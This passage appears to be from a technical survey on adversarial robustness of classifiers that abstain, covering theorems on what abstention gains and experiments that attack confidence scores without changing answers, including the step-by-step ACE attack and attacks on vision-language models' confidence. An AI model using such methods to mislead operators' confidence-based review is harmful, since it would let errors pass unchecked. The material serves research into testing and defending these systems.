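| How many wrong answers get through, averaged over thresholds? | AUGRC | Accuracy and AUROC, to show which of them changed |
| How bad are the most confident errors? | Selective risk at low coverage, or AURC | The number of errors behind the figure |
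| How many inputs can the system answer within an error limit? | Coverage at a fixed risk | The limit and the size of the calibration set |
| At which coverages does the ranking fall short of the ideal? | Selective classification gap | Accuracy at full coverage |
| What happens if the operator can reset the threshold? | Redrawn risk-coverage curve | The share of inputs under attack |
| What happens to a deployed system with a fixed threshold? | Coverage and selective risk at that threshold | The number of accepted errors among all inputs |
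| Can any allowed perturbation get an error accepted? | Robust error with detection | The rejection rate on clean inputs |
| How small a change can make the system abstain? | Robustness curve in α | The budget ε |
| What do wrong answers and abstentions cost together? | Total robust loss | The cost function |

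## What proofs say abstention can and cannot gain

Tramèr proved that, if computing time does not matter, a reject option at most doubles the perturbation budget that a classifier can withstand. This limits how much easier it can be to reject a suspicious input than to classify it correctly. Other proofs show much larger gains from abstention, but they assume a different kind of attacker or give the classifier more information.

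### From rejection to classification at half the distance

Tramèr begins with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that defence A, which answers every input, has 90% robust accuracy when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The second is that defence B, which can reject inputs, has 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. Experts would doubt the first claim because the best classifiers of the time reached about 79% at 4/255. Anyone who had B and unlimited computing time could use it to build A, even though the claim for B sounds more plausible.

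Suppose a selective classifier f is robust on an input x of class y. It answers y on x itself, and on every input within distance ε of x it either answers y or abstains. A new classifier g has no reject option and handles a possibly attacked input x̂ in three steps:

1. Run f on x̂. If f answers, give the same answer.
2. If f abstains, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f answers, and give that answer.
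3. If there is no such input, guess.

Now let an attacker move x to x̂, a distance of at most ε/2. If f answers x̂, the answer must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If f abstains, the search cannot come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and f answers it. The search may find some other input x′ instead, but

distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so f answers y there too. This means g is robust at ε/2 on every input where f is robust at ε. The robust error of g at ε/2 is therefore no higher than the robust error with detection of f at ε, and g makes no more errors than f on unaltered inputs.

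Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. If a sender writes every bit three times, the only valid words are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because one or two flips never turn one valid word into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid word. Step 2 corrects inputs in the same way, treating those that f answers as the valid words.

The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a selective classifier that is robust at ε if it rejects any input x̂ for which some input within ε/2 gets a different label. Suppose this rule accepted a wrong answer on some x̂ within ε of x. Every input within ε/2 of x̂ would then get the same wrong label, including the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the original classifier is robust, so it must get the right label, which is a contradiction.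 The larger radius lowers accuracy on clean data, because the selective classifier answers correctly only on inputs where the original classifier was robust.

### Why a slow classifier would still be surprising

For a neural network, the search in step 2 is an intractable optimisation problem, so nobody could use g in practice. A defender of B might therefore reply that a slow robust classifier is unremarkable. Tramèr admits he cannot rule this out, but gives reasons to doubt it. The construction leaves f unchanged, so g needs no more training data than f did, and robust classifiers seem to lack data. Other researchers had proved that, for one artificial task, greater robustness requires more data regardless of computation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. Also, g uses its extra computation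 only when classifying an input, which should help less than unlimited computation during training.

The reduction also extends some limits on classifiers to selective classifiers. If no classifier, however slow, can have both low clean error and low robust error at ε on some task, then no selective classifier can have both at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2, but the reduction gives 2ε.) Proofs that robust classification takes too much computation do not extend to selective classifiers, because g is itself slow.

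Tramèr used the reduction to check 14 published detectors of adversarial inputs. If a paper did not report robust error with detection, he bounded it by adding the rates of false alarms on clean inputs, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors. He then compared the resulting accuracy at ε with the best known robust accuracy of an ordinary classifier at ε/2. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had 5% ordinary errors, 19% missed attacks and 20% false alarms under an ℓ2 budget of 4, which implies at least 56% robust accuracy with detection. The best ordinary classifier he knew of reached 10% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.

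For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published figures implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. The implied accuracy was more than ten percentage points above the best known result in at least one test for nine of them, and 2 to 7 points above it for the other three. Adding the three rates can count the same input twice, so the implied accuracies may be too low. Tramèr's main explanation is that most authors had tested their detectors against fixed attacks instead of adaptive ones, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors. A detector that fails the check is not necessarily broken, but its authors would have to defend a breakthrough in classification that they never claimed. Certified systems, whose figures are proven, fit the factor of two closely, with 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 without rejection and 37% at 8/255 with it.

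### Small perturbations against large ones

The rule in Tramèr's converse rejects every input within ε/2 of the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues let the width of this strip vary. For a two-class classifier f* and a number δ between 0 and 1, their selective classifier abstains within δε of the boundary and otherwise gives the same answer as f*. Their Theorem 1 bounds R(α), the robust error when the classifier must answer correctly up to αε and may abstain beyond that:

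R(α) ≤ standard robust error of f* at max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}

Each term corresponds to one kind of failure. To force an abstention, the attacker has to bring an input within δε of the boundary, so a change of αε is enough if the input starts within (α + δ)ε of it. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker has to move the input δε past the boundary, so only inputs that start within (1 − δ)ε of it are at risk. Widening the strip therefore makes accepted errors harder to cause but abstentions easier to force.

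Suppose that f* makes no errors on clean data and that every input is exactly 3ε/4 from a straight boundary. The attacker's change must exceed the following sizes:

| δ | To force an abstention | To get a wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no strip) | impossible | 0.75ε |
| 1/4 | 0.50ε | 1.00ε |
| 1/2 | 0.25ε | 1.25ε |
| 3/4 | 0 | 1.50ε |

With δ = 1/4, no attack within the budget gets a wrong answer accepted, and the classifier still answers correctly after any change of up to ε/2. R(α) is therefore 0 for every α up to 1/2. Without the strip, the attacker can cause an error on every input. Widening the strip beyond 1/4 adds no protection within the budget and only makes the classifier abstain after smaller changes.

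The strip can increase the loss on inputs farther from the boundary. At a distance of 1.1ε, f* would have answered correctly under any allowed attack, but with δ = 1/4 a change of just over 0.85ε forces an abstention. Suppose 20% of inputs are at 0.8ε and the rest at 1.1ε. Without a strip, the attacker causes errors on the 20%, and the loss is 0.20. With the strip, the attacker can only force abstentions, which add up to a loss of about 0.06 under the ramp cost (1 − r/ε)², so the strip is worthwhile. If every abstention instead counts as a loss of 0.30, whatever the size of the perturbation, the total loss is 0.30 and the classifier would do better to answer everything.

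No other rule can avoid this trade-off entirely. Take two inputs a and b of different classes that are no more than (1 + α)ε apart. An attacker can move a by at most αε and b by at most ε to the same point. The classifier has to predict a's class there, because a has moved too little to permit abstention, and that is an accepted error for b. The classes must therefore be more than 2ε apart if the classifier must always be right (α = 1), more than 1.5ε apart for α = 1/2, and more than ε apart if it may abstain on any perturbed input (α = 0). Tramèr's factor of two is the ratio between the two extremes. Chen and colleagues note that his converse is the case α = 0, δ = 1/2 of their theorem. In that case, an input just over ε/2 from the boundary is still protected against wrong answers, but almost any change towards the boundary makes the classifier abstain.

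### The price on clean data

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved a trade-off that does not depend on distances. They treat classification as a choice between two hypotheses, each with a known probability density for the observations. The decision boundary stays fixed and the designer chooses a region in which to abstain. They define two errors:

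- nominal error: the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on
- adversarial error: the share of perturbed inputs that the classifier answers wrongly

Enlarging the abstention region raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error. This follows from the definitions. Abstentions on clean inputs count as errors, so a larger region turns some correct answers into errors and doesn't remove any existing ones. On perturbed inputs, it replaces some wrong answers with abstentions, which don't count as errors.

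For example, suppose the two classes are equally common and normally distributed, with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier has its boundary at 0 and abstains between −γ and γ. An attacker moves every observation 0.5 towards the other class.

| γ | Nominal error | Adversarial error | Clean coverage | Clean selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 100% | 15.9% |
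| 0.5 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 75.8% | 8.8% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 6.7% | 52.3% | 4.4% |

Nominal error triples, but the answers the classifier still gives on clean data become more accurate. The "worse performance" consists entirely of abstentions, which Al Makdah and colleagues penalize as heavily as wrong answers. Under Chow's rule, abstaining is never worthwhile at that penalty, so this scoring puts any selective classifier at a disadvantage.

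The theorem compares two abstention regions only when one contains the other. A designer who had put the region in the wrong place could reduce both errors by moving it. For one-dimensional inputs, Al Makdah and colleagues show that, at the best placement, extending the region slightly at any of its edges must give the same reduction in adversarial error per unit of added nominal error.

They also don't specify an attacker. The perturbed densities stay the same when the region grows, which assumes that the attacker does not adapt. An attacker who does adapt cannot cause more accepted errors than before, since any wrong answer that passes the stricter rule would have passed the old one. But the attacker might cause just as many, in which case the operator loses coverage without reducing accepted errors.

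### An attacker who cannot choose the direction

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) describes a setting in which abstention makes a decisive difference. Because a tiny change to an image can move a deep network's internal features a long way, the paper's attacker can move the feature vector any distance, but only along a random line through it or within a random subspace of higher dimension. The true class stays the same.

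Any classifier that always answers is vulnerable to this attacker, no matter how far apart the classes are. In a huge ball around the data in feature space, the classifier assigns at least one class to no more than half of the volume. An attacker who starts from an input of that class and moves a suitable distance in a random direction reaches a random point in the ball. For almost every such input, the classifier assigns that point to another class, and the attack succeeds, with a probability of nearly one half or more.

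The selective classifier finds the nearest training example in feature space, gives its class if it is closer than a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker's line has to pass within τ of a training example from another class. If that example is 10τ away, about 6.4% of directions pass close enough in two dimensions, but only 0.5% do in three. The chance keeps shrinking as dimensions are added. With m training examples, the nearest of another class at distance r, n₂ feature dimensions, n₃ dimensions open to the attacker and a constant c, Balcan and colleagues prove that

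probability of an accepted error ≤ m · (cτ / (r√(1 − n₃/n₂)))^(n₂ − n₃)

The bound is useful when τ is much smaller than r, so the classes have to be well separated. Abstention on clean data stays low only if the inputs of each class form clusters dense enough that a new input usually has a training example within τ.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment used 512 features and confined the attacker to one random line. A linear classifier on the same features had a robust error of 100%. With features trained on the class labels and τ = 2, the nearest-neighbour rule had a robust error of 4.8% and abstained on 3.3% of clean images. Its robust error rose to 33.4% without the initial step of deleting training examples that lay close to another class.

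Whether abstention helps depends on the confidence score. Balcan and colleagues point out that letting the linear classifier abstain near its boundary would not help, because a large enough movement takes the features far past the boundary, where the classifier is confident. The classifier can instead abstain on inputs far from every training example, but the attacker can then force an abstention on any input by moving it far from the training data. The robust error does not count these abstentions.

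### Seeing the whole batch before deciding

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker change the test inputs in any way. A classifier that judges inputs one at a time would fail in this setting, because an attacker who finds one input that it misclassifies without abstaining can submit that input thousands of times. The paper's learner receives the entire unlabelled test batch before it decides where to abstain.

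The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary two-class classifier h. It then searches for another classifier c from the same family that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on many inputs in the test batch. It rejects every input on which they disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such c disagrees with h on more than a small share ε* of the batch.

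The accuracy guarantee requires the true labelling function to belong to the family. That function agrees with h on the training data, because h makes no training errors. If h were wrong on more than ε* of the inputs still accepted, the true function would be a suitable c and the search would continue. Rejectron also rejects few unaltered test inputs, because they come from the same distribution as the training inputs, which it never rejects.

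With n training inputs and n test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share ε* of the attacked batch receives wrong answers, and the rule would reject at most a share ε* of the original batch, where

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, not the strip width from before. The VC dimension of the family, d, is the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the guarantee limits each error to about 6%. For some families, no algorithm can achieve an error below the order of √(d/n). If the best classifier in the family has an error rate of η, no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of √η.

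The guarantee gives no protection for ordinary image classifiers. With 50,000 training images, as in CIFAR-10, ε* exceeds 100% once d passes about 1,500, and even a linear classifier on the raw pixels has d = 3,073. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, attacked a neural-network version of the algorithm that chooses its rejections without labels. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, its robust accuracy with detection was 14.5%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary adversarial training without rejection, and the setting that did best against the attack rejected no inputs.

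Palumbo and colleagues also proved a result for limited perturbations, assuming that some classifier in the family stays correct under any change of up to 2ε. A learner that uses the batch but cannot reject inputs, as in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021), can then handle attacks of size ε, and adding rejection raises this to 3ε. In both cases the number of training examples needed grows in proportion to d, whereas the known bound for learning without the batch grows exponentially. However, the learner may find no classifier that meets its conditions, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

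Inputs can also arrive one at a time. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), an attacker inserts any number of inputs into a stream of genuine ones, and the learner receives the true label after each round. Every mistake counts against the learner, but abstentions count only on genuine inputs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner given the distribution of genuine inputs can make at most d · ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes over T rounds, while abstaining on at most two genuine inputs in expectation. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the bound is about 480 mistakes.

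The problem is much harder when the learner doesn't know the distribution. Blanchard and colleagues show that if the attacker fixes the inserted inputs in advance, a learner can keep to about T^α mistakes and d · T^(1−α) abstentions, for any 0 ≤ α < 1. Apart from constant factors, no learner can do better on every family. Choosing α to make the two counts equal gives roughly √(dT) of each, or 3,200 in the same example.

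### Why these results are compatible

| Result | What the attacker may do | What the abstention rule can use | Abstentions that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr | Any change up to ε | The input alone | On original inputs |
| Chen and colleagues | Any change up to ε | The input alone | After changes up to αε |
| Al Makdah and colleagues | Change the densities in a fixed way | The input alone | On unperturbed inputs |
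| Balcan and colleagues | Any distance, in random directions | The input and stored training examples | On clean inputs, in a separate bound |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Anything | The training data and the whole test batch | On unaltered inputs |

Tramèr's construction works because the classifier g can search all the inputs the attacker could have started from, which are those within ε/2. Balcan and colleagues' classifier is not given the attacker's line. If it were, it could search along the line until it found an input that the selective classifier answers, and abstention would again be unnecessary. Without the line, it would have to search in every direction and would find examples of every class. Tramèr's construction also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of a sticker-like patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does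 not obey it.

The reduction fails against Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee for another reason. Their error bound covers only inputs in the batch, and the search in step 2 would visit inputs outside it.

All five results let the classifier abstain on heavily altered inputs without penalty. This suits an operator who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers and has enough people to review the abstentions. The theorems offer little protection against mass abstention. The attackers in the last two rows can make the classifier abstain on every input they alter.

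Abstention could also be more valuable than Tramèr's theorem suggests once computing time is taken into account. A fast selective classifier might be robust at ε on a task where every classifier robust at ε/2 is too slow to use, and nobody has found an efficient version of the theorem's reduction that would rule this out. Turning a robust classifier into a selective one is easier. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) explains that a defender who can compute a more reliable answer can flag an input whenever the model's answer differs from it. This works for classification because each input has only one right answer. In generative tasks, two different answers may both be good, and *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that for some such tasks, detecting an adversarial input is strictly harder than correcting the output.

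### What worst-case theorems leave open about ranking

The theorems of Tramèr and of Chen and colleagues count abstentions on clean inputs as errors, so abstaining on an input that the classifier would naturally get wrong does not lower the measured error. Chen and colleagues' bound includes every clean error of f*, however far it lies from the boundary. Neither theorem therefore shows that errors will have lower confidence than correct answers, even before an attack.

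A guarantee at one threshold also doesn't ensure that correct answers rank above wrong ones below that threshold. Suppose no attack can get a wrong answer accepted at a confidence of 0.9. The guarantee would still hold if an attacker lowered the confidence to 0.8 on every wrong answer and 0.7 on every correct one. A system that abstains below 0.9 would then give no answers and make no mistakes. But if the operator always sends the least confident tenth to a clerk, the clerk will get only correct readings and the system will accept the errors.

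A detector can rank inputs well on average and still have high robust error. The area under the ROC curve averages over thresholds, so it gives no useful bound on robust error at any single threshold. For this reason, Tramèr mostly chose detectors with reported robust error or specific pairs of false-alarm and miss rates. His reduction applies at every threshold, so no choice of threshold can bring robust error with detection at ε below the lowest robust error that any classifier, however slow, can achieve at ε/2.

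To protect a ranking, a theorem would have to limit how far an attack can move the score. A correct answer stays ranked above an error if its lowest reachable score is higher than the error's highest. When the score is distance to the decision boundary, a label-preserving attack of size ε changes it by at most ε, so no such attack can reverse the order if the correct answer starts more than 2ε farther from the boundary than the error. None of these theorems provides a similar limit for softmax confidence, dropout or ensembles, so researchers have to measure or bound the movement for each model.

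## Experiments that change confidence but not the answer

The theorems give no limit on how far an attack can move a softmax, dropout or ensemble score, so researchers have tested this by attacking the scores directly. In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv used ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation) to try to give a classifier's errors higher confidence scores than its correct answers without changing any predicted class.

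### How ACE reverses a ranking

ACE handles each image x as follows:

1. Ask the target network for its predicted class and compare it with the true class.
2. Compute the gradient of the confidence score and keep only the signs, η = sign(∇κ(x)).
3. If the prediction is right, lower its confidence by moving to x − εη. If it is wrong, raise its confidence by moving to x + εη.
4. Ask the target for its prediction on the new image. If the class has changed, halve ε and repeat step 3, up to 15 times. If no step preserves the class, leave the image as it was.

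These steps can be smaller than those of an ordinary attack because a ranking depends only on differences between scores. Suppose a two-class network classifies one image correctly with a margin of 3 and another incorrectly with a margin of 2, where the margin is the predicted class's score minus the other class's score. An attacker has to lower the first margin by more than 3 to change that answer. The attacker can rank the error above the correct answer by lowering the first margin and raising the second by just over 0.5 each.

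Galil and El-Yaniv tested five networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Their black-box attacker computes gradients on ten ResNet50 networks, none of which is the target, and their white-box attacker uses the target's own gradients. The table shows AURC × 1,000 for softmax confidence at ε = 0.005. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so each can change by slightly more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The last two columns are reference points calculated from each network's error rate r. A random ranking has an AURC of r, and a completely reversed one has an AURC of r(1 − ln r).

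| Network | No attack | Black-box ACE | White-box ACE | Random ranking | Complete reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.9 | 436.9 | 555.4 | 240 | 582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 69.1 | 185.1 | 553.3 | 223 | 558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.7 | 236.9 | 624.8 | 282 | 638 |
| DenseNet161 | 66.8 | 209.8 | 521.6 | 229 | 566 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 207.8 | 572.3 | 265 | 617 |

Accuracy did not change in any case, staying at 76.01% for ResNet50 and 77.67% for EfficientNetB0, even though the white-box attack almost completely reversed the confidence rankings. Nearly every answer was wrong among the 20% of images on which EfficientNetB0 was most confident after the attack. Adversarial training of an EfficientNetB0 did not prevent this at the same budget.

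The black-box attack was much less damaging unless the attacker's networks resembled the target. It made the ranking worse than random only for ResNet50, which has the same architecture as the ten networks that supplied the gradients. The other four rankings became much worse but stayed better than random. With ten times the budget, the black-box attack made all five rankings worse than random.

At ε = 0.005, the white-box attack used an average step of only 0.0022 on ResNet50, because full steps would have changed the class of many images. An ordinary attack could therefore also have done a lot of damage at this budget. The advantage of leaving the class unchanged is clearer at ε = 0.0005, where ACE used most of its budget and still raised the AURC of ResNet50 to 269, worse than a random ranking. This shows how sensitive the score is, but an attacker who has to submit an ordinary 8-bit image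 file could not make a change of 0.0005, because it is only about an eighth of one brightness step.

A larger budget sometimes does less harm. At coverages above 60%, the black-box attack on VGG16 caused a higher selective risk at ε = 0.005 than at ε = 0.05. ACE takes one straight step, and Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that a long step overshoots. They suggest taking several small steps, as PGD does, so a better attack might have done more damage than the table shows.

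### Ensembles, dropout and SelectiveNet

Averaging several networks helped against the smallest changes. The next table gives AURC × 1,000 for white-box attacks on ResNet50 ensembles, as Galil and El-Yaniv report in their supplement.

| Networks in the ensemble | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 |
| 3 | 65.3 | 176.9 | 533.4 |
| 5 | 63.8 | 154.8 | 523.3 |
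| 10 | 63.0 | 133.7 | 510.5 |

At the smaller budget, using ten networks kept AURC at half the level of a single network. At the larger budget, it made little difference, despite taking ten times the computation. The black-box results again depended on what the attacker knew. Against five ResNet50 networks at ε = 0.005, an attack using gradients from other ResNet50 networks raised AURC to 279.1, which is worse than the 224 a random ranking would have scored. Using gradients from three different architectures raised it to 182.1.

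Monte Carlo dropout gave a little protection against the black-box attack and almost none against the white-box one. With 30 passes, MobileNetV2 had an AURC of 212.6 under the black-box attack at ε = 0.005, compared with 236.9 for its plain softmax score. Under the white-box attack, the figures were 622.9 and 624.8.

An attacker did not need the gradient of the averaged prediction here. Galil and El-Yaniv switched dropout off, attacked the softmax score of a single pass, and then measured the damage to the entropy over many passes. At ε = 0.005, this did more harm than attacking the entropy itself in three of four comparisons. They suggest that attacking the softmax score lets an attacker control the margin more directly.

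The same shortcut worked against SelectiveNet, which has a trained selection head. Galil and El-Yaniv trained it on CIFAR-10 with VGG16 as the shared network. Without an attack, it answered 77.8% of the test images with a selective risk of 0.67%. At the same coverage, a white-box attack with ε = 0.005 raised selective risk to 7.72% when it targeted the selection head and to 8.29% when it targeted the softmax score.

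The second figure is close to its maximum. The network misclassifies 6.46% of all images, so if it answered 77.8% of images and accepted every error, its selective risk would be 6.46/77.8, or 8.30%. The network had therefore classified nearly all the rejected images correctly, and the operator would have had a lower error rate by never abstaining.

### Pushing every score the same way

To use ACE, an attacker must know which of the model's answers are wrong, but Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that some attackers would not care whether an answer is wrong. Someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence whenever it approves a loan and lower it whenever it refuses one, regardless of whether the applicant deserves the loan. An over-confidence or under-confidence attack is simpler because it pushes every confidence score in one direction and requires no labels.

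Raising and lowering confidence cause different harms. In the sorting office, an over-confidence attack that lifts every score above a fixed threshold makes the machine sort all 1,000 letters. None of the 50 misreadings reach the clerk, and selective risk rises from 1% to 5%. An under-confidence attack on every letter causes mass abstention instead.

Ledda and colleagues give the example of a system that counts people in a crowd from surveillance video and reports its uncertainty to the police. If an attacker lowers the uncertainty, officers may trust a count that poor lighting has made too low. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* points out that an attacker with no medical knowledge could raise the uncertainty of a hospital's diagnostic system for every patient.

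In their experiments, Ledda and colleagues lowered the uncertainty of CIFAR-10 networks in two ways that leave the answer alone:

- The minimum variance attack makes repeated predictions agree with one another by reducing their variance directly.
- The stabilising attack raises the average probability of whichever class is already the most likely.

Each attack ran 150 steps of PGD with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The stabilising attack lowered variance and entropy further, even though it doesn't target variance. Neither attack reduced accuracy.

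At 8/255, the attacks lowered the variance of a five-network ensemble to about 10⁻⁶, but only to about 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout. Ledda and colleagues concluded that ensembles were the least robust method they tested. This does not contradict Galil and El-Yaniv's earlier finding that ensembles were more resilient than single networks, because AURC depends on how the scores rank the inputs, and an attack can shrink every variance a hundredfold without changing that ranking. Galil and El-Yaniv also never compared ensembles with dropout on the same architecture.

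A further test by Ledda and colleagues did examine the order in which images are rejected. They mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the network had never learned, so every answer to a CIFAR-100 image was an error. Without an attack, rejecting the most uncertain images removed mainly the unfamiliar ones. As the perturbation of the unfamiliar images grew, the network began to reject the familiar images first. The attacker only needs to know which images are their own and can shift the uncertainty of all of them in the same direction.

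Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, implemented both directions while requiring the predicted class to stay the same. Their under-confidence attack narrows the gap between the two most probable classes, and their over-confidence attack raises the probability of the predicted class. They then combined the two:

- The maximum miscalibration attack uses the true labels, like ACE, to raise confidence in errors and lower it in correct answers.
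- The random confidence attack picks a random confidence for each image and moves the score towards it, which needs no labels.

The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer that classified photographs of objects and German traffic signs. The measure was calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For a classifier with accuracy q and K classes, the maximum miscalibration attack provably cannot raise this error above 1 − q/K. With 80% accuracy and 100 classes, the limit is 0.992.

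Calibration error is a poor guide to whether abstention still works, because a score can be badly wrong as a probability and still rank inputs well. The combined attacks are more serious for a selective classifier. If the maximum miscalibration attack fully succeeds, every wrong answer gets a higher confidence score than every correct one. If the random confidence attack fully succeeds, error-detection AUROC falls to about 0.5. Obadinma and colleagues point out that the random scores look less extreme, so an operator who inspects them may not notice anything odd.

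### Dirichlet-based models

A year before ACE, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, had attacked the uncertainty scores of four networks that output a Dirichlet distribution:

- EvNet is the evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues.
- PostNet also estimates how common inputs like the current one were in the training data.
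- PriorNet trains on extra images from outside the task, to learn what unfamiliar inputs look like.
- DDNet learns to reproduce the varied predictions of an ensemble.

The uncertainty score was the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which is high when the distribution is spread widely over possible lists of class probabilities. Kopetzki and colleagues ran two kinds of attack, both with PGD under an ℓ2 budget. Label attacks maximise only the usual classification loss, while uncertainty attacks are optimised only to change the entropy.

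The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results as areas under precision-recall curves, in per cent. The last column shows how well the score separates CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers when the attacker tries to make the CIFAR-10 images look unfamiliar. Any answer on a house-number photograph would be an error.

| Model | Finds correct answers: no attack → label attack, ε = 1 | Detects label attacks, ε = 4 | Separates house numbers: no attack → uncertainty attack, ε = 0.5 |
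|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 98.7 → 1.2 | 31.2 | 81.8 → 22.4 |
| PriorNet | 92.9 → 24.9 | 35.4 | 54.4 → 17.9 |
| DDNet | 97.6 → 0.8 | 31.4 | 82.8 → 28.9 |
| EvNet | 97.9 → 4.0 | 42.5 | 80.3 → 21.7 |

These figures need to be compared with the share of positive cases, which is what a random ranking would score. When the task is to find correct answers, that share is the model's accuracy, which the label attack itself lowers. The sharp drop in the first column therefore reflects both lower accuracy and worse ranking, and the table alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

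The other two columns are easier to interpret. If each image appears once unaltered and once attacked, random guessing detects attacks with a score of 50, and a completely reversed ranking scores about 31. PostNet and DDNet are almost at that minimum, so they were more certain about nearly all the attacked images than about the originals, even though the attack ignored uncertainty. With the standard test sets, separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers has a random score of about 28 and a minimum of about 15. At ε = 0.5, three of the models are below the random score, and at ε = 4 all four are within about a point of the minimum. (These reference points treat correct answers and CIFAR-10 images as the positive cases. The paper's text has them the other way round, but its lowest figures would then be impossible.)

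Attacks in the opposite direction, which made house numbers look familiar, did similar damage. In the one exception to the failure to detect label attacks, PostNet scored 99.0 for the largest perturbations on a table of sensor readings from electric motors. This may be because it is easier to estimate which inputs are common in such data than in images.

### Entropy in Bayesian models

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, and averages predictions over that distribution. The spread of the averaged prediction is supposed to reflect what the model does not know. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) showed that an attacker can increase or decrease that spread.

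The attacker chooses a target prediction and changes the input to bring the model's average prediction closer to it. The attacker can raise entropy with a target that gives every class the same probability, or lower it with one that gives a single class all the probability. The attack estimates the gradient by sampling weights from the model's distribution, so it doesn't need an exact formula for the average.

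Arce and colleagues tested two attacks on a small network, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, trained to read the handwritten digits in MNIST. The first attack raised the network's entropy on digits, and the second lowered its entropy on images of the letters A to J, which it had never seen. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the first attack made entropy nearly useless for telling digits from letters. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder, but at the same budget it also removed almost all of the difference in entropy between digits and letters.

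The next experiment used an equal mix of digits and letters and kept only the images with the lowest entropy, as a selective classifier would. Without an attack, the kept images were mostly digits and accuracy was high. After the attack, accuracy fell sharply at every level of coverage. The attack can also change the predicted class, so some of the fall may come from digits whose answers changed.

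Bayesian linear regression shows why some uncertainty is hard to attack. If the noise variance σ² is known, the variance of a prediction at input x is

xᵀΛ⁻¹x + σ²

where the matrix Λ grows as training data accumulate. An attacker who changes x can alter only the first term, and with plenty of varied data this term is tiny. With just ten training points, Arce and colleagues could raise the variance by moving inputs away from the training data. With 1,000 points and two unrelated input variables, an attack with a budget of 2, or two standard deviations of an input, could not change it. The same attack succeeded when the two variables were almost perfectly correlated, because the data then contain little information about inputs that break the correlation. More training data therefore limit this attack only if they cover the directions in which the attacker can move. In *A unified Bayesian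 framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) propose defences that treat the attacker's change as another unknown quantity to average over.

### Confidence in whole sentences

ACE preserves one class label, but many current systems answer in words. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, that answer questions about images. For each model, they used 1,000 items from each of three question sets, half answered correctly and half incorrectly. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 but had to leave the generated text exactly the same. They checked this after saving each altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file, so rounding could not undo the attack unnoticed.

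The tests covered seven confidence scores, including the probability of the words in the answer, small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, and a measure of how stable the answer is when that activity changes. For each of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the median AUROC across the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83 without an attack. An attacker who knew which answers were correct reduced all 12 medians to 0.09 or less. AUROC fell below 0.5, the level of chance, in 83 of the 84 individual tests and was 0.52 in the other.

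Khanmohammadi and colleagues also measured how much weaker the attack is without the labels. Their label-free attacker treats high confidence as a sign that an answer is correct, so it lowers high scores and raises low ones. For the two scores they tested this way, the median AUROC fell to between 0.29 and 0.44, which is still worse than random. A good confidence score helps this attacker, because exactly reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.8 gives one with an AUROC of 0.2.

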